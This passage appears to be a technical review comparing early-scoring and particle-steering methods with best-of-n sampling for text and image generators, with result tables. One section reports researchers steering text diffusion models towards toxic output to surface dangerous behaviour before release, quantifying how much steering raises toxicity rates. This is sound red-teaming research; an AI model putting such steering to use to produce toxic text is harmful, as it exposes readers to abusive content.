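For Llama-3-8B, the win rate of best-of-n barely changed between 480 and 3,840 replies, so using this reward model to choose from more replies had stopped improving the text. Speculative Rejection's lead there must have another cause, possibly that its winners had to score well at several lengths, which could remove replies that score well only once finished. The gains in reward were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its shorter replies, which leave time for fewer rounds of rejection.

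### Process rewards and blocks

Cheshmi and colleagues compare early rejection with a beam search that keeps several partial solutions and scores each completed reasoning step with a process reward model. Early rejection instead scores the steps after a fixed number of tokens and completes only the best quarter. They report that it needs 1.4 to 9 times fewer operations than the beam search at similar accuracy. The comparison shows how much compute a search saves by scoring sooner, but not whether either search beats best-of-n.

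The paper's tables also allow a comparison at equal compute. On MATH-500, with Llama-3.2-3B as generator and MathShepherd as scorer, the ordinary search with eight candidates reached 48.0% accuracy with 27.5 × 10^18 operations. Early rejection with the earliest check, after 32 tokens, could use 16 candidates for the same compute but reached only 44.6%. With the latest check, after 128 tokens, 16 candidates reached 48.7% with 18.9 × 10^18 operations. For Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the ordinary eight-candidate search with this 16-candidate search raised accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% and cut compute by about a third.

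In most settings, the method used the least compute with the latest check, at 128 tokens. This is strange, because the method turns into ordinary search as the check moves towards the end of a step, so its compute use should eventually approach the baseline's. Cheshmi and colleagues say that later checks let fewer weak candidates through, and that weak candidates tend to run long. If so, part of the saving comes from choosing shorter solutions rather than from stopping early.

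Blockwise Controlled Decoding, a method from Mudgal and colleagues, chooses among K continuations for each block and generates about as many tokens as best-of-K. It did not match best-of-K on human preferences in tests that kept both methods equally far from the original language model. Because blockwise decoding chooses repeatedly, it can use fewer candidates than best-of-K at the same distance.

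Mudgal and colleagues ran two tests at a fixed generation budget. In the first, the reward was length and K was 4, 8 or 16. Blockwise decoding did better than best-of-K applied to a model retrained with DPO, by a margin that grew with K. In the second, the reward was for helpful and harmless replies, K was 4, and both methods used the DPO model. They performed equally well. The second test is fairer because both methods start from the same model. It gives no evidence that trained prefix scores beat best-of-n at equal compute when the reward is a human preference.

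With blockwise decoding, the program can send the first block to the reader as soon as it chooses that block, while best-of-K has to complete every reply first. Comparisons at equal compute don't measure this practical advantage.

### Feynman-Kac steering and its replication

For images, Singhal and colleagues compared Feynman-Kac steering, their particle method, with best-of-4. Both used four candidates and 100 denoising steps. The final ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.898 with steering and 0.737 with best-of-4. A single image averaged 0.187, so the gain over a single image was 29% larger with steering than with best-of-4. Steering used slightly more compute, because it also decodes and scores images at intermediate steps.

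Guimarães and Perona later ran the public implementation of the same method, again with four particles and ImageReward, and got mixed results.

| Study and generator | ImageReward, best-of-4 | ImageReward, steering | GenEval, best-of-4 | GenEval, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 0.737 | 0.898 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Singhal and colleagues, SDXL | 1.236 | 1.298 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
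| Guimarães and Perona, SD 1.5 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.531 |
| Guimarães and Perona, SDXL | 1.098 | 1.189 | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| Guimarães and Perona, SD 3.5 | 1.336 | 1.294 | 0.747 | 0.742 |

Different prompts are one possible cause of the disagreement on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Singhal and colleagues measured ImageReward on prompts from the ImageReward paper, while Guimarães and Perona used GenEval prompts, on which a single image has an average ImageReward score of −0.159. But both studies also measured GenEval scores on the same prompts, and steering scored higher than best-of-n in one and lower in the other, so the prompts cannot fully explain the disagreement.

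The experiments also differed in the number of steps (100 against 64) and in the baseline's sampler. Guimarães and Perona used a deterministic sampler for best-of-4 and a random one for steering. Singhal and colleagues describe only a random sampler for their base models, so their best-of-4 presumably used it too. A better sampler for the baseline would make steering look worse even if the early scores were unchanged. Chance may also account for some of the disagreement. If ImageReward varies by about one point between images, an average over 553 prompts and three runs has a standard error of roughly 0.025, which is larger than the gap of 0.015 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

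Guimarães and Perona also report results for a method they call breadth-first search (BFS). It uses the same particles, early scores and sampler as their Feynman-Kac runs, but resamples more evenly and puts less weight on the early scores than on later ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, these two changes raised ImageReward from 0.640 to 0.820 and GenEval from 0.531 to 0.564, well above best-of-4. The early scores evidently contained useful information that the original resampling did not use well.

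Under the original rule, the program draws each of the four new particles independently. Even if all four current particles have equal weights, each has a (3/4)^4, or 32%, chance of being dropped in each round, so the program loses about a third of its variety for no reason. Under the more even rule, four equally weighted particles all survive.

### Discarding, copying and steering by gradient

A program can use an early score to start with more candidates and discard the weak ones, to copy promising ones, or to adjust the latent to raise the score. Each use requires different things of the sampler.

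Copying needs fresh randomness. Suppose a program runs four candidates to some checkpoint, copies the best-scoring one four times, finishes the copies and keeps the best. With normally distributed rewards, the expected gain in standard deviations is

1.03 · (r · c + √(1 − c²)).

Here c² is the share of the variance in the final reward that is determined by the states at the checkpoint, and r is the correlation between the early score and the true value. The first term comes from choosing a good state, and the second comes from differences that later arise between its copies.

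If the state determines half the variance and the scorer is perfect, the gain is 1.46, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4 with the same generation compute. With r = 0.5 the gain falls to 1.09, and below r = 0.41 copying does worse than best-of-4. Choosing when to copy is also a tradeoff, because early states predict the final reward poorly and copies made late in the run hardly differ.

With a deterministic sampler, c is 1 and the second term is zero, so the gain is 1.03 · r, which cannot exceed that of best-of-4. Discarding doesn't have this problem because it needs no differences between copies. The program only has to keep the best candidate, and it uses the saved compute to try more samples of starting noise.

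Adding randomness to a flow model so that copying works can make the images worse. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Guimarães and Perona tried several amounts of added noise and used the largest that did not lower the final reward, which was about a tenth of the current noise level at each step. The built-in random mode adds much more noise and gave worse images.

Discarding also works when candidates differ in something other than noise, such as the prompt. Guimarães and Perona had a language model write 24 versions of each prompt, kept the starting noise fixed and dropped the weaker versions during generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 this gave a GenEval score of 0.533, compared with 0.512 for best-of-4 over the same kind of rewrites. A particle method would need a way to vary the prompt mid-run.

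Steering by gradient works with deterministic samplers too, because it changes the latent itself. But it needs a reward model that the program can differentiate, and it takes much longer. Singhal and colleagues report these figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.44 | 2.4 s |
| One image with gradients | 0.668 | 0.245 | 0.45 | 20 s |
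| Four particles | 0.898 | 0.263 | 0.54 | 8.1 s |
| Four particles with gradients | 1.290 | 0.268 | 0.56 | 55 s |

The program could generate eight ordinary images one after another in 20 seconds, and best-of-4 already reaches 0.737. Using gradients on a single image therefore gives a lower reward than best-of-n at equal time. Combining particles and gradients gives by far the highest reward, but it takes as long as generating about 23 ordinary images, and the paper has no best-of-23 result for comparison.

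### Progressive Seed Pruning

Guimarães and Perona's own method, Progressive Seed Pruning, discards low-scoring candidates before they are finished. It starts with eight noise arrays and uses a deterministic sampler. After a quarter of the steps, it scores the one-step clean predictions and keeps the best four. At the halfway point it keeps the best two, then finishes both and picks the better one. The total compute is 8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4 complete runs.

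The last two columns of the table show the GenEval score and the share of images that people judged to match the prompt. ImageReward does the scoring in every case. DSearch is a tree search that branches from promising latents.

| Generator | Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.594 |
| SD 1.5 | DSearch | 0.783 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
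| SD 1.5 | Seed pruning | 0.827 | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| SDXL | Best-of-4 | 1.098 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| SDXL | DSearch | 1.186 | 0.589 | 0.649 |
| SDXL | Seed pruning | 1.224 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| SD 3.5 | Best-of-4 | 1.336 | 0.747 | 0.831 |
| SD 3.5 | DSearch | 1.144 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| SD 3.5 | Seed pruning | 1.380 | 0.747 | 0.841 |

Pruning raises ImageReward over best-of-4 on all three generators. Both methods use the same deterministic sampler, so this is clean evidence that the early scores are worth the compute they use. The gain in GenEval shrinks from 0.032 on the weakest generator to nothing on the strongest.

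A total of 249 people judged whether images matched their prompts. They rated 8,295 images, one for each combination of 553 prompts, five methods and three generators. Three people rated each image, and the majority verdict was used. Pruning came first on every generator, but it beat best-of-4 by only about 17 of 553 images (3 percentage points) on each of the two older generators and about six (1 point) on Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the judgements were independent, each margin would have a standard error of two or three percentage points, so none is convincing alone. Pruning led on all three generators, though, which makes a small real benefit likely.

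Guimarães and Perona also measured how often the eventual winner survives each cut. Dropping four of eight seeds at the quarter mark keeps the winner about 80% of the time, and dropping two of the remaining four at the halfway mark keeps it about 90% of the time. If the two cuts were independent, the best of the eight seeds would reach the end 72% of the time, compared with 25% for random cuts. When the best seed is dropped, the best survivor is usually nearly as good. Each cut lowers the final ImageReward by about 0.01 on average, except on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the loss is larger.

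The schedule matters little. Guimarães and Perona stored the scores of complete runs and used them to test many other schedules, which is possible because the sampler is deterministic. The best schedules improved on the simple one slightly or not at all. Many of them kept three candidates past the halfway point and dropped one near the end.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, pruning took 37.6 seconds per prompt, compared with 36.0 for best-of-4 and 71.7 for best-of-8. It therefore tries eight seeds in little more time than best-of-4 takes to try four, a speedup of at most a factor of two. This is far below the factor of 16 to 32 for text, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. A short text prefix takes up little memory, so one GPU can hold thousands at once. A noisy latent has its full size from the first step, and every denoising step takes the same amount of compute, so even with a perfect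 early scorer, starting thousands of images would take more memory and compute than starting thousands of text prefixes.

### The Flux comparison

Yu and colleagues compared more methods on Flux.1-dev, with enough compute to generate about six complete images. Each column uses the same reward model to guide generation and to score the resulting images. The deterministic versions of the particle methods start with more candidates and remove duplicates after resampling, so they discard candidates instead of copying them. Guimarães and Perona call the improved particle method BFS.

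| Method | Sampler | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Deterministic | 0.3029 | 22.61 | 0.994 |
| Best-of-6 | Deterministic | 0.3211 | 23.26 | 1.385 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | Random | 0.3133 | 22.71 | 1.336 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | Deterministic | 0.3161 | 23.19 | 1.331 |
| Improved particle method | Random | 0.3154 | 22.86 | 1.333 |
| Improved particle method | Deterministic | 0.3225 | 23.11 | 1.365 |
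| Best of 13 at 40% of the steps | Deterministic | 0.3184 | 23.14 | 1.376 |
| Full method of Yu and colleagues | Deterministic | 0.3314 | 23.35 | 1.682 |

With a random sampler, both particle methods score lower than best-of-6 on all three rewards. With a deterministic sampler, they do better in most cases, but only the improved method beats best-of-6, and only on HPSv2.1. Kim and colleagues' method, which uses a random sampler, reached an ImageReward of 1.125 with the same number of denoising steps.

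The row with 13 candidates is the single-cut program from the start of this section. By the break-even rule, it needs a correlation of at least e(6)/e(13) = 1.27/1.67 = 0.76 to match best-of-6. The rankings that Yu and colleagues measured at 40% of the steps imply a correlation of about 0.73, so the program should lose narrowly, and it does on all three rewards. The ordinary reward models are therefore just short of the accuracy needed for a single early choice to improve on best-of-6.

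The full method of Yu and colleagues drops half the candidates after each 20% of the steps and uses reward models fine-tuned on early predictions. Its gain over a single image is 1.8 times that of best-of-6 on ImageReward, 1.6 times on HPSv2.1 and 1.1 times on PickScore. But it also uses Repel to make the candidates more varied, and a more varied pool has a better winner even if the scorer is no more accurate.

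The paper's test of fine-tuned early scores, whose baseline scores differ somewhat, also included versions with Repel:

| Version | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 0.3331 | 23.59 | 1.534 |
| Pruning only | 0.3338 | 23.63 | 1.582 |
| Pruning and Repel | 0.3409 | 23.56 | 1.603 |
| Pruning and tuned scorer | 0.3349 | 23.72 | 1.820 |
| All three | 0.3443 | 23.67 | 1.843 |

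Pruning with ordinary reward models only slightly outperforms the best competitor. Repel accounts for most of the further gain on HPSv2.1 but little of it on ImageReward. Neither table includes best-of-6 with Repel, which would show how much variety adds without early scoring.

Another experiment in the paper weakens the case against copying. Yu and colleagues varied how they split a fixed budget between starting new candidates and producing variants of the best one so far. Without Repel, the split made almost no difference. New candidates were clearly better only when Repel made them more varied. Part of the advantage of discarding on Flux therefore depends on having a varied pool.

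### Where the gains shrink or mislead

Guimarães and Perona expect pruning to help most when the reward depends on coarse features, which settle early, and less when it depends on fine detail or aesthetic quality. Their results on SDXL fit this. The HPS reward, which partly reflects aesthetics, rose only from 0.290 with best-of-4 to 0.294 with pruning. DSearch and the method of Kim and colleagues, which keep choosing between variants later in the run, reached 0.301 and 0.302.

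Reward can also rise while other measures of quality fall or stay the same. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSearch had a much higher ImageReward than best-of-4, but people judged only 51% of its images to match the prompt, compared with 59% for best-of-4. On SDXL, Feynman-Kac steering raised ImageReward by 0.091 over best-of-4, while HPS fell from 0.290 to 0.284 and the human rating fell slightly. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, gradients raised the ImageReward of a single image by 0.48 but left HPS unchanged.

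Pruning may be less prone to this because it never alters a run. The unmodified generator would have produced the selected image from one of the eight seeds anyway. Methods that copy or push latents can move step by step towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. Still, pruning cannot correct a reward model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues show failures on prompts with negations, such as a bed frame with no mattress.

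Guimarães and Perona found that GenEval scores rise with ImageReward but level off at high rewards, which explains why pruning improved ImageReward but not GenEval on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Pruning also helps less on generators already trained on human preferences. On a version of SDXL retrained with DPO, pruning raised GenEval only from 0.657 with best-of-4 to 0.667.

Early scoring helps less when the generator is fast or the scorer is slow. Yu and colleagues note that decoding takes a considerable share of the time in models that need only a few steps, and that their method is less suited to large vision-language reward models. In both cases, each early score uses compute that best-of-n could put toward another finished image.

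## Experiments that cross the two cases: token-based images and diffusion text

Generators that make images from tokens or write text by diffusion help separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the generation method. Several of them fall between ordinary language models and image diffusion models.

| Generator | Medium | State halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Text | The first tokens are final and the rest are missing |
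| LlamaGen, Janus-Pro | Image | The same, with image tokens in a fixed order |
| Infinity | Image | A coarse version of the whole picture is final, and finer detail is missing |
| Show-o | Image | Some patches are final and the others are blank |
| MDLM, LLaDA | Text | Some words are final and the others are blank |
| SSD-LM | Text | Every word in the current block is noisy |
| Flux, Stable Diffusion | Image | The whole latent is noisy |

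### An image in 13 sizes

Infinity-2B, a token-based image generator with two billion parameters, makes an image in 13 stages called scales. The first scale is a single token for the whole picture, and each later scale adds a larger grid of tokens with finer detail. One network pass produces all the tokens of a scale:

p(image | prompt) = ∏ p(r_k | prompt, r_1, …, r_{k−1}), with k running from 1 to 13,

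where r_k stands for the tokens at scale k. This is the language-model formula with whole grids in place of single tokens. Earlier grids never change, so the first k scales form a prefix. Unlike half a sentence, this prefix covers the entire output. The program can enlarge the grids to full size, add them together and decode the sum into a coarse picture.

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, used beam search to choose among such prefixes. At every scale, the search extends each of three prefixes in five ways. It then generates the remaining scales for all 15 candidates and keeps the three whose finished images score highest.

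The search finishes 195 images over 13 scales. Later rounds start from stored prefixes, so it needs 15 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 1,365 network passes. Generating 195 independent images would take 195 × 13 = 2,535 passes. The table shows the results on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, with ImageReward used both to guide the search and to score the final images. Random search is another name for best-of-n, and greedy search keeps only one prefix.

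| Method | Images scored | Network passes | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | – | 13 | 0.94 |
| Random search | 195 | 2,535 | 1.48 |
| Random search | 390 | 5,070 | 1.52 |
| Greedy search | 195 | 1,365 | 1.58 |
| Beam search | 195 | 1,365 | 1.59 |
| Beam search | 390 | 2,730 | 1.68 |

Riise and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens suit search better than continuous noise does, because the program can drop weak paths early and reuse stored computation. They compare their results with those of Ma and colleagues for Flux.1-dev, a diffusion model six times as large. Random search did best on Flux, which reached an ImageReward of 1.58 with 96 images and 2,880 passes. The smaller model matched that score with fewer than half the passes.

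### What the beam search shows

The beam search completes every candidate image before scoring it, so each score comes from a single rollout. Its success therefore doesn't show whether a reward model can accurately score a coarse image.

It does show that early scales determine part of the final reward. If they did not, continuing from a successful prefix would be no better than starting again. Riise and colleagues also found that the scores of the finished candidates varied most at early scales. All candidates in a greedy search share the scales chosen so far, so this spread is an estimate of Var(R | s), the variance in reward that remains once the prefix is fixed. Much of the reward therefore seems to depend on the first few choices.

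None of this requires discrete tokens. The tree search of Jain and colleagues stores and reuses noisy latents in much the same way, though it needs a sampler that adds fresh randomness. Riise and colleagues attribute the advantage to the discrete token space based on their ablations. However, these vary the reward model, the budget and the sampling temperature, and no experiment replaces the discrete tokens with continuous ones.

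The saving in passes also overstates the saving in compute. The beam search runs the first scale 15 times instead of 195, but it runs the last scale, which has by far the most tokens, 195 times, as random search does. If the number of tokens grew with the square of the scale's number, and compute grew with the number of tokens, the saving in compute would be about 22%, compared with 46% in passes. The beam search still has the gain in reward after this correction, because random search reached only 1.52 even with twice as many images.

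The comparison with Flux is harder to interpret. Riise and colleagues acknowledge that a pass takes different amounts of compute in different architectures. The search methods also differ, since the Flux result comes from random search. When both models used random search, Flux gained 0.61 points of ImageReward from 96 images and Infinity gained 0.54 from 195, so the diffusion model made better use of independent candidates on this measure.

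On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about colours, shapes, positions and numbers, most of Infinity's gain came from choosing among many images. With ImageReward as the guide and 195 images, random search raised the average score over six categories by about 0.08, and beam search by 0.09. The published Flux result used only 64 images.

### Scoring the coarse picture

In *TTS-VAR*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) decoded the coarse picture from Infinity-2B after each scale and scored it with ImageReward. They then checked whether the highest-scoring candidate also gave the best finished image. Agreement was low at first and became high enough to be useful from about scale 6. Resampling at scale 3 gave worse final images than best-of-n, while resampling at later scales helped somewhat.

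Under the same assumption about token numbers, the first six of Infinity's 13 scales use 11% of the total computation. On Flux, the ranking by early scores was still weak after 20% of the denoising steps. Infinity can therefore support useful scores after a smaller share of the computation, because it starts with small grids, whereas a noisy latent is full size from the first step.

Chen and colleagues use this with a shrinking pool of candidates. To end with N images, the program starts with 8N. At early scales it cuts the pool to 6N and then 4N without a reward model. It groups the images by their features from DINOv2, a general image network, and keeps one from each group to preserve a variety of layouts. At scales 6 and 9 it uses ImageReward to cut the pool to 2N and then N.

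| Method | Finished images | Network passes | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 2 | 26 | 1.255 | 0.709 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 52 | 1.347 | 0.724 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 104 | 1.414 | 0.736 |
| Shrinking pool | 2 | 96 | 1.414 | 0.740 |

The shrinking pool uses nearly as many passes as best-of-8. Its compute, estimated from tokens, is about that of generating 3.4 complete images, and it clearly outperforms best-of-4. Chen and colleagues likewise report better results than best-of-n with less than half the operations. These results are much better evidence for early scoring on token-based images than the beam search results.

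Most of the benefit depends on having spare candidates to discard. With a fixed pool of two or four, resampling at scales 6 and 9 raised ImageReward by only 0.003 and 0.006 over best-of-n. In the full method, adding the score-based cuts to the grouping step raised it by 0.15 and 0.10. Discarding also worked better than copying for diffusion images when the sampler was deterministic, since the copies stayed identical. Here copies can differ, so the small gain from resampling must have another cause. It may be that too little of the image is still undecided by scale 6 for the copies to differ much.

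The choice of potential also affects the ImageReward score. With a pool of two, best-of-n scored 1.255. The difference potential, which favours pictures whose score has just risen, scored 1.173. Potentials based on the current score and the best score so far scored 1.257 and 1.251.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor early scores to the fixed tokens, which the generator cannot refine as a diffusion model refines a noisy image. Fixed tokens explain why dropping or keeping the wrong candidate early does lasting harm, but not why the early scores are wrong. If an early scale commits the picture to four apples instead of three, and later scales cannot repair it, the coarse picture should be more informative to an accurate scorer than it would be if the count could still change.

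The more likely problem, also seen in diffusion, is that ImageReward was trained on finished images and coarse ones look different. The DINOv2 features support this explanation because they show rough outlines from scale 2 onward. Fine-tuning the reward model on coarse images, as Yu and colleagues did with blurred predictions from Flux, would test it.

### Pictures with missing patches

Show-o, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, makes images by masked diffusion. It starts with blanks, called mask tokens, and predicts a token for every blank at once. The sampler keeps the high-confidence predictions, turns the rest back into blanks and repeats (*Show-o*, 2024). The order in which patches appear therefore depends on the picture, while LlamaGen produces its tokens row by row.

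Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, tested step-by-step scoring on Show-o. They call Show-o an autoregressive generator but also note that it uses discrete diffusion. Their scorers are versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that outputs yes or no for whether an image fits the prompt. One version scores 20 finished images and selects the best. Another scores the candidates at each of the 18 steps, and generation continues from the best one.

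| Scorer | GenEval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Step by step, without extra training | 0.53 |
| Step by step, fine-tuned | 0.55 |
| Finished images, without extra training | 0.61 |
| Finished images, fine-tuned | 0.63 |
| PARM | 0.67 |

When the scorer had not been trained on partial images, using it to select at each step was no better than taking a single image. Guo and colleagues give two reasons. Early images are too blurry to judge, and the first clear one usually appears between steps 8 and 12. Late images are clear, but they all come from the same earlier choice, so they hardly differ and the scorer has little to choose between.

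Fine-tuning on 300,000 examples helped surprisingly little, and the training labels may be partly responsible. For each partial image, the program generated four completions and labeled the partial image "yes" if at least one was good. Suppose one partial image leads to a good result 30% of the time and another 60%. The first would be labeled "yes" 76% of the time and the second 97%. The labels therefore hide much of the difference between a moderately promising partial image and a very promising one.

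PARM, the scorer that Guo and colleagues propose, starts evaluating a partial image once it rates the image clear enough. It drops candidates that seem unlikely to end well, then chooses among the remaining images when they are finished. PARM outperforms the fine-tuned scorer of finished images, but it starts with the same 20 candidates and only removes some, so its lead cannot come from having more to choose from. Removing candidates early would not help a perfect scorer of finished images. The final scoring must therefore contain errors that the earlier check helps to catch, or PARM's additional training must have made it a better scorer.

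PARM also did well on generators that produce image tokens in a fixed order. On LlamaGen, the GenEval score rose from 0.32 for a single image to 0.39 with the fine-tuned scorer of finished images and 0.46 with PARM. On Janus-Pro, the scores were 0.80, 0.89 and 0.91. These generators are the closest image counterpart to ordinary text generators, but Show-o is the only generator for which Guo and colleagues determined when pictures become clear.

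### Between a prefix and a noisy latent

Masked diffusion works the same way for text. The state is a passage where each position holds either a final token or a blank. An ordinary prefix is the special case where all the blanks come at the end.

A masked state resembles a prefix because the revealed words are readable and, with the usual samplers, permanent. The network also predicts words for all the masked positions at once, as it does for every part of a noisy latent. Drawing a word for each masked position from these predictions, which the sampler has already computed, gives a complete draft.

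The draft has a fault much like the blur in a one-step clean image prediction, except that the draft consists of definite words that can contradict each other. Suppose the state is "___ red apples sit on a blue plate, all ___ of them ripe", and the two blanks will become either "three" twice or "four" twice, with equal probability. The network correctly gives each word a 50% chance in each blank, but filling the blanks independently produces a contradiction half the time. With d linked blanks, the chance of a consistent draft is 2^(1−d), or about 6% for d = 5. Averaging the scores of many drafts reduces the random variation but doesn't remove this error, because every draft comes from the same independent predictions.

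The order of the blanks alone does not determine how informative the state is. In the earlier toy model, where every token adds an independent amount to the reward, the best correlation with the final reward from m revealed tokens is √(m/L), wherever they are. Real text differs because a masked generator can reveal a conclusion before the reasoning that should support it.

Some samplers can revise tokens they have already revealed. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) mentions one called ReMDM, which can turn revealed tokens back into blanks, bringing the state closer to a noisy latent. Unlike left-to-right writing, masked diffusion also allows a choice of which blanks to fill first, and the paper notes that this choice strongly affects quality and speed.

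### Steering text diffusion towards fluency

Singhal and colleagues applied Feynman-Kac steering to two text diffusion models. SSD-LM adds continuous noise to a representation of the words and writes in blocks of 25 tokens, while MDLM is a masked model. Both models continued 15 prompts by 50 tokens. The researchers resampled the particles 50 times per run, using the difference potential, and scored complete drafts with reward models that had not been trained on unfinished text.

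One reward was the text's fluency as scored by the language model GPT-2, and another used a simple model of three-word sequences (trigrams). A third came from a classifier that labels sentences as acceptable English or not. The larger GPT-2 XL then measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Generator and reward | Result measured | One text | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 | Four particles |
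|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, GPT-2 | Perplexity | 23.2 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| SSD-LM, trigrams | Perplexity | 23.2 | 15.9 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| SSD-LM, acceptability | Acceptable texts | 68.3% | 93.8% | 97.2% | 95.7% |
| MDLM, GPT-2 | Perplexity | 85.3 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| MDLM, trigrams | Perplexity | 85.3 | 52.1 | 45.9 | 40.3 |
| MDLM, acceptability | Acceptable texts | 28.9% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 69.8% |

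Steering with four particles beat best-of-4 in all six rows but best-of-8 in only two, so it usually helped somewhat less than doubling the number of finished texts. But it was a much better use of compute than longer sampling, since running SSD-LM for ten times as many steps lowered perplexity only to 18.8.

The steered runs require more scoring than best-of-4. By default, the program draws four drafts of each MDLM state and averages their rewards. With four particles and 50 rounds, it scores 800 drafts, while best-of-4 scores four texts. The extra scoring takes little compute with a trigram model but could take a lot with a large reward model.

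### Steering towards a rare attribute

The gains were far larger for toxic language, which the models rarely produce. Singhal and colleagues steered both models towards it to show how steering could help find dangerous behaviour before a model's release. They used one classifier to guide the steering and a second to check the results.

They also changed the scorer without using gradients, which makes this a cleaner test than their ImageNet experiment. For SSD-LM, they added noise to 26,000 toxic and 26,000 harmless texts and had the model predict the clean text in one step. They then fine-tuned the guiding classifier to recover the original labels from these drafts. For MDLM, they kept the classifier and averaged over 16 drafts instead of four.

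| Method | SSD-LM, guiding classifier | SSD-LM, second classifier | MDLM, guiding classifier | MDLM, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Best-of-8 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Eight particles | 25.0% | 29.7% | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| Eight particles, improved scorer | 39.0% | 38.0% | 64.7% | 51.7% |

If best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of its texts is toxic, the best-of-8 results imply that a single text is toxic about 0.6% of the time for SSD-LM and 0.5% for MDLM. Matching the ordinary steered rates would then take about 45 independent texts for SSD-LM and 160 for MDLM. Scores on drafts clearly contain useful information here, even without special training.

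Repeated selection amplifies that information. If a slightly hostile draft is kept in one round, the sampler can generate several versions of it and keep the most hostile. Best-of-n can return a fully toxic text only if one is generated by chance.

The improved scorers helped both generators, and most of SSD-LM's gain also appears in the second classifier's results. For MDLM, the share of toxic texts rose by 11 points when measured by the guiding classifier but by only three when measured by the second, so part of that gain is specific to the guiding classifier. Adding particles helped more than improving the scores. With four particles, the fine-tuned classifier raised SSD-LM's share of toxic texts from 8.4% to 15.2%, while using eight particles with the ordinary classifier raised it to 25.0%.

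Particle methods for masked text are still developing, for example in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

### When the draft gets the answer wrong

A draft can reveal a hostile tone long before it contains a correct calculation. In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured how early LLaDA, a masked language model with eight billion parameters, reaches correct answers. They stopped generation after a given step, filled all remaining blanks in one pass and checked the answer. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. For each task, the first column shows LLaDA trained with rewards for correct final answers, and the second adds the paper's proposed training method.

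| Steps completed | GSM8K, final-answer reward | GSM8K, process reward added | Countdown, final-answer reward | Countdown, process reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 64 | 13.0% | 19.3% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 32 of 64 | 24.3% | 30.9% | 6.6% | 27.3% |
| 48 of 64 | 50.0% | 50.6% | 19.5% | 37.1% |
| 64 of 64 | 72.6% | 72.9% | 33.2% | 51.6% |

With the final-answer reward, at least two thirds of the GSM8K problems that LLaDA eventually solved still had a wrong answer in the halfway draft. On Countdown, the share was at least 80%. Dropping every candidate whose halfway draft was wrong would therefore lose most of the eventual successes. A complete draft is of limited use when the reward depends on one exact result.

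As a remedy, Xie and colleagues tried a process reward model, which judges the reasoning as well as the answer. The model had been trained on ordinary solutions written in order. They treated every 16 denoising steps as one reasoning step and used the model's scores as an additional training reward. The model often failed to return a valid number, and on the MATH benchmark its scores rose steadily during training while accuracy fell.

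This is a clear warning against using a scorer for ordered text on partly masked text. It is weaker evidence about steering, because each training update could push LLaDA further towards whatever the reward model scored too highly, while steering has only a limited number of selection rounds.

Their own method compares completions instead of scoring masked text. For a state x_t on the way to a finished answer, the process reward is

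success rate of completions from x_t − success rate of completions from a fully blank start.

A positive value means that the steps up to x_t have made a correct answer more likely. This is the same idea as estimating a value from rollouts. One rollout per state was again noisy, while three or more worked much better. Each training iteration took 3.42 seconds with the extra completions, up from 3.19 without them, compared with 7.58 seconds with the process reward model.

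On Countdown, the method also made unfinished outputs easier to judge. The halfway draft was correct for 27.3% of problems instead of 6.6%, a much larger relative gain than in final accuracy. The effect on GSM8K was much smaller. This training changes the generator so that its drafts resemble its final answers sooner, whereas fine-tuning a reward model adapts the scorer to unfinished outputs.

### Which process suits early scoring

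Singhal and colleagues argue that diffusion makes early scoring easier, because an existing reward model can score the draft at each step. Earlier particle methods for ordinary language models either worked only with rewards that a short look-ahead could determine, or required training a scorer to account for the missing text.

Riise and colleagues favour token-based generation, but their evidence doesn't show how partial scores on token-based images compare with those on diffusion images. Their search benefits from storing and extending good prefixes, but it scores only finished images. Their doubts about searching with diffusion models are also based on methods that modify the noise, but dropping weak seeds has since beaten best-of-n at equal compute on several diffusion models.

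The text diffusion experiments support Singhal and colleagues' argument when a rough draft already shows what the reward measures, as with toxicity. LLaDA's halfway answers and Infinity's coarse pictures show the argument's limits. Infinity's pictures cover the whole image, but ImageReward misranks them before about scale 6. SSD-LM adds another complication because it drafts only the current block of 25 tokens. While it writes the first half of a 50-token text, the second half is missing, as it would be with a prefix.

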